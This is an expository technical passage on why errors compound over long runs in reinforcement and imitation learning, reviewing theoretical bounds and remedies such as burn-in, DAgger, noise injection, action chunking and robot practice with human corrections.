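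The problem already arises in training. Algorithms with a replay buffer usually train recurrent networks on short extracts from long episodes, and each extract needs a hidden state to start from. Running the network over the episode up to that point would give the right state, but *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) notes that this can be infeasible for long episodes. Starting from zeros takes little compute, but in use the network has a hidden state of zeros only at the beginning of an episode. An extract from the middle therefore trains it on a combination of memory and surroundings that does not occur in use.

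In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) compared two alternatives that need little computation. One saves the hidden state in the buffer when the agent acts and starts the extract from that saved state. The other, called burn-in, runs the network over the first part of the extract without learning from it, so that the hidden state has time to recover from a bad start. They measured error as the difference between the network's value estimates and those it would have given with the correct hidden state. Saving the state reduced this error more than burn-in did, and using both gave the most reliable gains. Their agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games, although that result reflects the whole design, not just the choice of starting state.

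A saved hidden state, like a stored value estimate, goes stale as training changes the network. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to adjust the saved states by gradient descent along with the network's parameters.

None of this helps if a deployed run is longer than any training episode. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied that case in language models with a recurrent state, such as Mamba. Their set-up isolates memory better than a robot experiment could, because only the hidden state can become unfamiliar. The model reads a fixed text, so its errors cannot affect what it reads next, and the words at position 8,000 are much like those at position 800.

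Mamba models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens got worse at predicting the next token beyond that length. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the numbers in the hidden state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. A smaller model began to fail on long texts only after it had trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text recommended for its size under a standard rule. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the models overfit to the hidden states that occur early in a text.

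If that is right, training on the missing states should cure the problem, even without longer passages. They gave Mamba-2 models another 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, and varied the hidden state at the start of each passage:

- Random noise helped the model with 370 million parameters slightly and did nothing for the larger ones.
- Noise with the same mean and variance as real final states helped the models with 370 and 780 million parameters but not the one with 1.3 billion.
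- The final state of an unrelated passage worked for all of them, up to 32,000 tokens.
- The final state of the preceding part of the same long text worked about equally well.

After 500 steps of training on states from unrelated passages, the models handled texts of 128,000 tokens. Each training example was only 2,048 tokens long, but in a sense the training still covered long runs. The final state of one passage usually carried over something from the passage before it, and the model started from a state of zeros only 10% of the time, so an average chain covered about ten passages, or 20,000 tokens.

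A model could also pass this test by ignoring everything but the last 2,048 tokens. To rule that out, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu hid a five-digit number in a long text and asked for it at the end. After training with the fitted noise on 2,048-token texts, the 780-million-parameter model found the number every time in 256,000-token texts. Copying was harder. A small model trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 47% of the characters right at length 300 when trained with passed-on states, and 27% when trained without them.

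Plain noise failed, so randomising a robot's starting pose will probably help only if the poses resemble the ones the robot drifts into. A simple way to get such poses is to save states from late in long runs and start new episodes from them.

### Distant goals over familiar ground

A run can also get longer without reaching new states. When a robot that has practised short trips in every part of a building has to cross the whole building, only the combination of start and goal is new. A theorem by Myers and colleagues covers this case. They say a policy has horizon generalization if being optimal for all nearby goals makes it optimal for distant ones too.

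The proof relies on a property called planning invariance. If the best route to a distant room goes through a certain door, the robot's next step should be the same whether its goal is the room or the door. A policy with this property gains nothing from a separate planner that breaks the trip into stages. The policy must also be good at short trips, because a policy that moves at random has the property too.

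In practice some accuracy is lost with distance. Myers and colleagues describe the loss by η, the share of the success rate that remains each time the distance doubles. They also define a policy's reach as its success rate summed over all distances, measured in units of the distance at which it still always succeeds. Each doubling covers twice as much new distance as the last, at η times the success rate, so its contribution changes by a factor of 2η. The sum is

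reach = 1 + η/(1 − 2η) if η is below ½, and infinite otherwise

For η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, hardly more than with no generalization. For η = 0.8 the reach is infinite, but the success rate still falls to 51% after three doublings and 11% after ten.

The first experiment used a small maze and 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of the possible pairs of start and goal occurred in the same walk. Myers and colleagues estimated distances from the walks, then repeatedly shortened any distance that was longer than a route through a third place. A policy that followed the corrected distances generalized almost perfectly to long trips.

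When neural networks replaced the table, the network's design made a large difference. CMD-1, a method whose learned distances always obey the triangle inequality, had an η of about 0.8. Methods that measured straight-line distance between learned representations scored about 0.5, and a standard network without such a constraint did worse. On a simulated four-legged robot trained only on goals within 10 metres, some methods still reached goals farther away, but none did so perfectly. In tests with a larger maze and a simulated humanoid, goals were up to 50 metres away, five times the training distance, and CMD-1 again retained more of its success than the standard alternative.

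### How the need for data grows with length

A policy might still need far more data to learn a long task, even if every state in it is familiar. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studied tasks with a finite number of states and actions, where rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode. It proved that the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy in these tasks grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon H. This disproved a 2018 conjecture by Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal that the number has to grow at least in proportion to some power of H.

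The proof starts from a finite list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible task of the given size. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed depends only on the logarithm of its length. The algorithm reuses data so that it doesn't have to test each policy separately. It records the outcome each time it takes an action in a state, then simulates a new policy by drawing on these records, using each only once per simulated run. It runs a policy for real only if the simulation is too likely to run out of records. That happens when the policy visits some state and action more often than earlier policies did, so each real run adds missing records, and the number of missing records is limited.

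When the horizon grows from 300 steps to a million, a factor of 3,333, the bound on the number of episodes rises by a factor of between 6 and 14. But these are full-length episodes, so the total number of steps still grows more than in proportion to the horizon. The result therefore does not show that training on 300-step episodes is enough for a million-step run. The permitted loss also grows with the horizon. If the reward is spread evenly and the policy may lose 1% of it, the policy can lose 3 steps' worth of reward in the short task and 10,000 steps' worth in the long one.

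The bound grows much faster with the number of states, and doubling that number multiplies the episodes required by about 32. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the number of states stays the same however long the run is, so a longer episode returns to each state more often and yields more data about it. A robot whose joints wear or whose memory drifts keeps entering new states, and returning to old states provides no data about the new ones.

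## How imitation errors grow with the length of a run

A policy that copies an expert has no data about states the expert never enters. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which records the expert's state and action at every step and uses supervised learning to predict the action from the state. Engineers can then measure the error rate, ε, which is how often the policy picks a different action from the expert on recordings held back from training. Because those recordings also come from the expert, ε describes the policy only in states the expert enters.

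### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived the quadratic worst case mentioned earlier in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Over T steps, a policy with error rate ε can collect up to T²ε less total reward than the expert, if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

If the policy and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events, they stay in identical states until the policy first picks a different action. The chance of a disagreement averages ε per step, so the chance of at least one in T steps is at most Tε. The policy loses nothing unless there is a disagreement, and then it loses at most T, because no step is worth more than 1. Its expected loss is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

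The worst case is a task in which one mistake spoils that step and every later one. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the bound this way. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1 steps. Summing over all t gives

expected steps lost = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε

With ε = 0.001, the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, and the losses are:

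| Length of run | Steps lost if a mistake spoils all later steps | Steps lost if the policy repairs each mistake at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the loss by about 75 in the middle column and by 10 in the last. For short runs the loss is close to εT²/2, half the bound, because the first mistake comes halfway through on average. The quadratic growth ends at around 1/ε steps, when most runs already contain a mistake and the share that do has little room to rise. Most real tasks lie between the two columns. Ross and colleagues proved a year later that if the expert could take over after any mistake and limit the resulting loss to u steps, the total loss is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the states the policy itself reaches.

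Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction. A model learns to predict the next symbol from the correct previous one, with error rate ε, and then has to work from its own previous output. The expected number of errors over T symbols can be as high as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 errors in 100 symbols and 284 in 1,000. It applies to a sequence with two possible symbols, where a slip makes every later symbol wrong until another slip cancels it. The share of wrong symbols therefore levels off at half.

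These examples take ε as given. In practice ε depends on the training data, and a sensible training method might never produce a policy that errs at a fixed rate. Ross and Bagnell illustrated the quadratic growth in loss with a small imitation task, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves that task perfectly after a single demonstration.

### How many demonstrations a longer task needs

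Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how much a learner must lose if it has N demonstrations, each T steps long. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, S, in which the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps. The learner can't use the expert's actions at step 5 to predict those at step 6, so it has to learn a separate table of actions for every step.

If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, behaviour cloning can go wrong only in states that are missing from the demonstrations. When the expert is in some state at step t with probability p, all N demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)^N. The state's contribution to the error rate is p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than about 0.37/N because common states almost certainly appear in the data and very rare ones are seldom visited. Adding up S states gives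 an error rate of at most about 0.37S/N, and the quadratic bound turns this into a loss of order ST²/N.

No other method can improve on that rate in the worst case. In a state missing from the demonstrations, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, so it has to guess. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed tasks in which these guesses cause compounding errors for any algorithm. The share of the total reward lost is of order ST/N, so keeping that share constant on a task ten times as long takes ten times as many demonstrations. Each demonstration is also ten times as long, so the total number of recorded steps is a hundred times as large.

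The same limit applies even if the learner can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. So in the worst case, methods that query the expert, such as DAgger, do no better than plain cloning.

Knowing how the environment responds helps. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case that copies the expert in every state found in one half of the demonstrations. It chooses its remaining actions so that, after leaving those states, it would visit other states about as often as the expert does in the other half. If the expert doesn't act at random, the loss is at most of order ST^1.5/N, so making a run ten times longer multiplies the bound by about 32 instead of 100. The calculation can be very hard for long runs, but an approximate solution is enough.

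### When the lost share stays constant

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that cloning with log loss can avoid the quadratic growth if the policy uses the same rule at every step. Cao and Xie (2026) summarise the result and build on it in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. Minimising log loss, which is also the standard loss for language models, means maximising the total log-probability of the expert's recorded actions. Because adding log-probabilities corresponds to multiplying probabilities, this also maximises the probability of the complete demonstrations. The analysis can then bound how often entire runs differ from the expert's without adding up a separate error for each step.

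The argument is short if the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite list of M candidate policies. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of all runs. The chance that it agrees with all N demonstrations is (1 − p)^N, which is less than e^(−pN). The chance that any such candidate on the list survives is at most M·e^(−pN), and this falls to δ when

p = log(M/δ)/N

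The bound does not depend on the number of steps T. With a million candidate policies and 18,400 demonstrations, one can be 99% sure that the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most 0.1% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000. By comparison, a policy with a fixed error rate of 0.001 per step makes at least one mistake in 63% of its 1,000-step runs.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. If mistakes are scattered and one 1,000-step run in a thousand goes wrong, the error rate per step, ε, is one in a million, and the bound T²ε is one step. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so ε falls as the task gets longer.

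The table compares the rates, leaving out constant factors. It assumes a reward of up to 1 per step.

| What the analysis assumes | Reward lost over T steps | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate ε per step | T²ε | Tε |
| S states, a separate table for every step | ST²/N | ST/N |
| One rule for all steps, deterministic expert | T·log M/N | log M/N |
| One rule for all steps, expert that acts partly at random | T·√(log M/N) | √(log M/N) |

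The total loss in the last two rows still grows with T, but only because longer tasks have more reward to lose. If the total reward is 1 however long the task is, for instance because the only reward is for success at the end, the loss does not grow with T.

Sharing one rule across the steps is essential. A learner that chose separately among M rules at each step would have M^T combinations to consider. The logarithm of that number is T·log M, which brings back the quadratic rate. For the tables that Rajaraman and colleagues studied, with A possible actions per state, this calculation gives ST²·log A/N, which matches their result except for the factor log A. Even with sharing, a longer task may require a more complicated rule, which increases log M. The proof also assumes that the expert's own policy is among the candidate rules.

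Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on an Atari game. As the horizon grew, the loss relative to the expert did not change on Walker2d and fell slightly on the Atari game. They also found that, without further assumptions about the class of candidate policies, querying the expert cannot in general improve on cloning with log loss, even in tasks where mistakes are easy to recover from.

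The guarantee requires demonstrations as long as the deployed run, which seriously limits its use for a policy trained on short runs and used on long ones. Suppose the demonstrations last 100 steps and the policy runs for 1,000. If every later stretch of 100 steps in the expert's run resembles the demonstrated ones, the chance of a departure is at most ten times as high, or 1% in the example above. The guarantee does not cover later stretches that contain new states.

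### Small errors in continuous actions

So far, a mistake has meant choosing a different action from the expert's. That works for moves in a board game or words from a fixed vocabulary, but a robot's action is a list of forces or positions, and a learned policy will practically never match those numbers exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the expert's action varies gradually with a number between 0 and 1. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate this function to within about 1/n, but its chance of matching the action exactly is zero. Its error rate under the earlier definition is therefore 100%, and bounds that assume a small ε don't apply.

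What matters then is whether the small errors shrink or grow. In a stable system the effect of a disturbance fades. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this condition. If two runs start in the same state but receive different actions, the gap between them is at most

C × (latest difference in actions + ρ × the one before + ρ² × the one before that + …)

with ρ below 1. For C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, actions that differ by 0.001 at every step never push the runs more than 0.01 apart. But a policy reacts to the state it is in, so a gap in the state changes its next action. If it reacts in the wrong way, it can keep enlarging an error that would have faded on its own.

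Their proof uses a pair of systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v. In one version of the example, the systems are

system 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, next y = −0.75x + v

system 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, next y = v

Both are stable if left alone, and each has an expert that keeps it stable. The demonstrations here start with x = 0, where both experts choose u = −0.75y and v = 0. They would react differently to an error in x, but x stays at zero, so the recordings never show how. A smooth policy that copies them well therefore has roughly the form u = −0.75y + ax, and training gives no information about a. The 0.75y terms cancel, leaving

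system 1: next x = (1.5 + a)x

system 2: next x = (−0.875 + a)x

An error in x shrinks in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. The best compromise multiplies the error by about 1.19 at every step in either system, or roughly 240-fold over 32 steps. A policy that did nothing would be safe, because in system 1 a positive x makes y negative, which pushes x back, but copying the expert cancels that push.

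The initial error in x comes from other demonstrations, which start elsewhere. In those demonstrations, the expert's first action follows a complicated curve and brings x exactly to zero. The learner knows the curve only approximately, so it leaves x slightly off zero, and x is the one direction in which no demonstration shows a correction.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for tasks of this kind, the loss on execution for a run of T steps is at least of order 1.05^T times the best achievable copying error, up to a ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 300. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, even one that has access to the reward. It is limited to policies that depend only on the current state, vary their average action smoothly with it, and add the same amount of randomness in every state. If the system can be unstable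 without the expert's control, the factor is 2^T and applies to every type of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions.

They also trained policies on the stable system from the proof and measured how far x strayed from zero. With ordinary cloning, the error during execution rose as training went on, even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and x ended up closer to zero than it did under the learned policies. This measure doesn't capture whether the policy does anything else the expert does, so useless random actions can score well. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better than ordinary cloning. When they executed several actions at a time without checking the state in between (action chunking), the exponential growth disappeared.

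Policies that change over time or use memory can help, as a simpler case shows. Suppose the next x is either 2x + u or −2x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. If u is a fixed smooth function of x, the error grows in at least one of the two cases. A policy that alternates between u = 2x and u = −2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions must cancel the first term, and x then stays there. A policy with memory can instead infer the sign from the result of its last action. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) likewise proves that predicting the expert's actions from past states reduces the compounding of errors.

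Better data can also limit how errors grow. If the expert's states are spread out around its usual path, as they are when noise disturbs it, the demonstrations include corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss from plain cloning is then at most proportional to T times the copying error, plus a term for how often the expert nears the edge of the region the demonstrations cover well.

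### Why the results differ

The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues assumes that the learner cannot generalize from one state or step to another. Foster, Block and Misra avoid the quadratic rate because one rule covers all steps and the learner can match the expert's choices exactly, or their probabilities closely. The exponential result of Simchowitz and colleagues drops the assumption of exact matching, and requires that the learner does not know how the system responds and has no demonstrations of the corrections it will need. If the learner knew which of the two systems it was in, it could choose a suitable value of a.

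*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also attributes the difference to whether actions are discrete or continuous. But continuous actions do not always lead to exponential growth, since the loss in Walker2d, which has continuous actions, did not depend on the horizon. A language model picks from a finite vocabulary and uses the same parameters for every word, so it comes closer to meeting the assumptions of Foster, Block and Misra.

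Some robot policies now also pick from a finite vocabulary. They divide the range of each joint command into bins and predict a bin, much as a language model predicts a word. Rounding an action to the middle of its bin adds an error ε_q that more data cannot remove. Cao and Xie show that with log loss, an expert that acts partly at random and a stable system, the loss is at most of order

T·√(log M/N) + T²·ε_q

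There is no exponential term, but the policy has to be smooth in a stronger sense than before. The probability that it chooses different bins in two states must be at most proportional to the distance between them.

A deterministic policy usually can't meet this condition, because its choice jumps at the edge of a bin. Cao and Xie allow it small jumps if the expert's action doesn't change too sharply with the state. In the pair of systems above, this limit would require the action u to change by less than one unit per unit of change in the state x, but the expert for system 1 changes u by 1.5 units. Their positive result for deterministic experts therefore doesn't cover the hard example, and the two papers are consistent.

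Even the improved bound is weak for long runs. With 256 equal bins across a range from −1 to 1, ε_q is 1/256. Ignoring constants, the rounding term, T²·ε_q, exceeds the total reward after 256 steps. Cao and Xie reduce this term to T·ε_q by running the policy in a learned simulation of the environment. The robot then executes the resulting actions without observing its real state. The simulated run stays close to the expert's, and in a stable system the robot's errors fade. But the robot cannot respond to disturbances, and an accurate simulation of a long run can be hard to learn.

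The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn a set of discrete actions to represent the expert's movements as accurately as possible. Cao and Xie construct a stable task in which such a set has a tiny average error on the expert's data but still loses a constant share of the reward, even with unlimited demonstrations. Equal bins limit the rounding error everywhere, including in states the expert never visits.

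The motors' control settings can also change how much an error grows. Many robot policies output target positions, and a low-level controller pulls each joint towards its target like a damped spring. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives a bound on the risk of failure that depends on both the policy's error on held-out data and how much the controller amplifies errors. The bound is tightest for soft, heavily damped settings and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones. An engineer who compares settings only by held-out error may therefore pick the wrong one.

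There is also evidence that imitation policies often amplify errors outside such constructed examples. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes experiments that added an error to a policy's actions and tracked how it spread from individual states. The error clearly died out in few of them. Where the measurement was precise enough to give a growth rate, the error often grew, though the rate varied a great deal between states. The rate also depended on how long the experimenters tracked the error, because short windows covered mainly the initial growth, while longer ones included the point where the error stopped growing. Extrapolating exponentially from the first few steps could therefore greatly overstate the error late in a run.

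## Methods that keep an imitating policy on course

A driving policy trained only on an expert who stays in the middle of the lane has no examples of how to return there after drifting. Engineers can create these examples by altering the recordings, by disturbing the expert's driving, or by letting the policy make its own mistakes and asking the expert what to do next. They can also make the policy react less often to what it observes, so it has fewer chances to enlarge an error.

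### Off-course examples for driving

*ALVINN* (1989) describes one of the first learned driving systems, a small neural network that steered a van using a camera. Dean Pomerleau trained the first version on computer-generated pictures, which can show the road from any position. A later version learned from a person's driving. Since a good driver stays near the middle of the lane, the camera images rarely showed the van off course. Software therefore shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, which showed the road as it would look if the van were off-centre or pointing the wrong way, and labelled each one with the steering that would bring the van back.

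In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windscreen to capture some of their off-centre training views. The network steered using the middle camera, but in training it also received the left and right images, labelled with steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. For positions in between, software warped the nearest image as if everything below the horizon lay on flat ground. On a typical local drive, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time.

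Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, at the driverless-car company Waymo, found that even 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for pure imitation in complex traffic. Their system, *ChauffeurNet* (2018), planned its path on a top-down drawing of the road and the other vehicles, so they could move the car without having to generate a new camera image. They displaced it at one point of a recorded drive and fitted a smooth path through the new point and back to the original route. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road, so the training objective included penalties for both.

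This kind of data augmentation works only if engineers can determine both what the policy would observe off course and what it should do there. Engineers can use geometry to work out both for a car half a metre from the middle of the lane, but they have no such formula for a robot hand that has half dropped a cup. Data augmentation also covers only the errors that engineers thought of, which may not be the ones the policy makes.

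### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, finds out which errors the policy makes by running it:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
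4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

This is a form of on-policy training, because the states come from the learner's own actions. If the policy does badly in unfamiliar states, those states are added to the next round's training data, so it can't keep failing there indefinitely unless it can't learn the right actions.

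How much this helps depends on whether the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. Ross and colleagues measure this with u, a term in their linear bound, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. When a kart drifts slightly to the left, u is small because a good driver corrects the drift within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is as large as the number of steps, T.

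The bound follows from replacing the expert by the policy one step at a time. Compare a run in which the policy makes the first ten decisions and the expert the rest with one in which the policy makes the first eleven. They differ in a single decision, in a state that the policy itself reached. If the policy disagrees with the expert there with probability ε, the change costs at most uε on average. Adding up all T replacements gives

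total loss ≤ uTε

With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 5, the policy loses at most 5 steps' worth of reward, whereas under the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning it could lose all 1,000. But ε is harder to keep low in the states the policy itself visits than on the expert's recordings.

Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger gets close to the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the states collected. The proof requires a suitable training loss and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which would be thousands in the example above, but 15 to 20 rounds were enough in their experiments.

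One experiment used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A human expert provided the steering to imitate. The policy was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among several policies, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

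They also trained policies to play Super Mario Bros., in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy that ended up right against one had no example of how to get past it and often stayed stuck. DAgger collected examples of this situation, and its policy learned to get out of it. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples, the policy travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 if the expert controlled some of the steps in the early rounds. The expert's control probably helped because the first policies spent so much time stuck.

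In a third test, on handwriting, the policy read a word one letter at a time, using its previous prediction to help with the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was probably smaller here because a wrong prediction changes only one part of the next input, not the image of the next letter.

These gains are consistent with the result that querying the expert can't in general improve on cloning with log loss, because that result assumes that the expert's own policy is among those the learner can choose from. A linear formula with a few hundred pixels as input can't reproduce a human driver. It can't fit every state well, and DAgger favours accuracy in the states that the learned policy will actually reach.

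The main practical difficulty is getting labels from a human expert. A planning program can label any state instantly, but a person finds it hard to say how far to turn the wheel while someone else is driving. Running a half-trained policy on a real machine can also be dangerous.

### Disturbing the expert

Noise injection avoids both difficulties, because the expert stays in control and the half-trained policy never runs. Thomas Zhang, Daniel Pfrommer and colleagues analyse it in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While the expert demonstrates the task, the system adds a small random disturbance to each action before executing it. The expert then has to correct the resulting error, and the recording includes the correction. DART, an earlier method by Laskey and colleagues (2017), shapes the noise to resemble the learner's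 errors, which requires several rounds of training. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues use plain random noise and collect all the data at once.

The recording has to contain the action the expert intended, without the noise, or the policy learns to copy the noise too. Some demonstrations should also have no noise at all. Suppose an expert can bring a robot with many joints exactly to its target in one step. If noise disturbs every step, the robot always ends up a short distance from the target, and with many joints that distance is almost never close to zero. A policy could then match the expert in every recorded state and still do the wrong thing at the target, where an undisturbed run spends most of its time.

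Plain noise works because it enters the system through the actions, as the policy's errors do. It pushes the robot furthest in the directions where action errors grow most, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the policy will need them. In the pair of systems discussed earlier, x stayed at zero, so the demonstrations could not show how the expert reacts to an error in x. Noise in the action u moves x away from zero, and the expert's next action shows that reaction.

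Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between the policy's run and the expert's, added up over all steps. For an even mixture of clean and disturbed demonstrations, they prove that

error over the run ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × copying error on the demonstrations

where σ is the size of the noise. Growth in proportion to T replaces the exponential growth that is otherwise possible. The robot may be unstable when left alone, but the expert must be able to stabilise it. The robot's dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must also be smooth, which means that a small change in the state never causes an abrupt change in behaviour. The bound gets tighter as σ increases, so larger disturbances are better up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is.

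The experiments used the simulated half-cheetah and humanoid, with 300-step demonstrations from experts trained by reinforcement learning. The largest disturbance for the half-cheetah changed each of its six joint commands by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even with this much noise, policies improved when trained on the actions the expert intended, but training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic. With enough noise, collecting data once worked about as well on the half-cheetah as DAgger and DART, which each collected data over five rounds. On the humanoid, it was more reliable than either. The humanoid's episodes end when it falls, so a poor early policy gives DAgger little useful data.

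The drawback is that someone has to disturb the expert during the task. That is easy in a simulator and may be acceptable for a slow robot arm, but Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues warn that it may be undesirable in very dexterous tasks.

### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking works with ordinary demonstrations. The policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot executes them before the policy observes the state again. Observing the state less often can make the robot more accurate because, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed, a cloned policy can enlarge an error that would have faded by itself by reacting to it in the wrong way. Suppose the gap between the robot and the expert's path shrinks by 10% per step if nothing reacts to it, and each reaction by the policy makes it ten times as large. A policy that reacts at every step multiplies the gap by nine each time.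 If it reacts only once every 22 steps, the gap shrinks slightly more than tenfold in between, which is just enough to cancel the reaction. If each reaction made the gap a hundred times as large, 44 steps would be enough.

The theorem by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues has the same logarithmic pattern. Once chunks are longer than a fairly small minimum, the error over the whole run is at most a constant multiple of the copying error, regardless of the run's length. The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback from the policy and that each chunk is a plan that would be stable in some simulated system, even an inaccurate one.

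The first experiment used chunks of 1 to 16 actions on a six-dimensional version of the pair of systems above. All the policies copied the demonstrations almost perfectly, with training errors of at most one in a million, but chunking again reduced the growth of errors during execution.

They then used "tool hang", a difficult simulated task for a robot arm, with 50 or 100 demonstrations. Chunking might also succeed because it copes with hidden information or with experts who solve a task in several different ways. To rule out these explanations, they used a trained policy as the expert, made it deterministic and gave the learner the full state. Chunking still raised the success rate substantially. Predicting more actions helped somewhat, but executing more of them before observing again helped more. Success fell when the chunks became too long. At 20 actions per second, a robot executing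 a chunk of 32 acts for about a second and a half without a new observation.

The arm in this task met the stability condition because a low-level controller pulled it towards the positions the policy chose. The half-cheetah has no such controller. Chunking performed very badly there, although noise injection had worked well.

The two methods can also be combined, and some noise in the demonstrations helped with tool hang as well. But long chunks lose part of the benefit, because their later actions include the expert's corrections to disturbances that had not yet happened when the chunk began, and the learner cannot predict these corrections.

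### Corrections and practice on real robots

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They already use chunking; Physical Intelligence's π0.6, for example, predicts 50 actions at a time, enough for one second. The robot typically executes only about the first 20 before the model predicts again, according to Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) in *RL Token*.

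Chunking does not make imitation reliable enough for practical work. According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time with demonstrations alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time. In December 2025, the company's fine-tuned policies succeeded an average of 52% of the time on a set of difficult household tasks, though it had not done everything possible to raise their reliability.

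*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method that adds human corrections and reinforcement learning to training on demonstrations. After this initial training, the robot attempts the task many times, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong. These takeovers are a variant of DAgger that suits people better, because the operator takes control to correct the robot instead of labelling states without controlling it.

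Corrections alone are not enough, as Amin and colleagues explain. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts do it inconsistently, and it can't teach subtle qualities such as speed. Recap therefore also learns from the robot's unaided attempts, including the failures. A value function estimates how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts. The method then calculates the advantage of an action, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

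advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before

Each step has a reward of −1. If the robot is estimated to need 100 more steps, and ten steps later it is estimated to need 85, the advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, which means the robot progressed faster than expected. If it instead fumbles a cup and the estimate rises to 160, the advantage is −10 − 160 + 100 = −70.

The policy trains on all the data, with an extra input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot works on its own, the input is set to "positive" to elicit the better kind of action. Bad attempts can therefore stay in the training data without the policy imitating them.

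Amin and colleagues tested this on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. After practising on the robot, the model completed more than twice as many espressos and items of varied laundry per hour as before, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at every task except the varied laundry. Most failures in box assembly came from running out of time. For the boxes, the model practised in two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections raised success to 97%.

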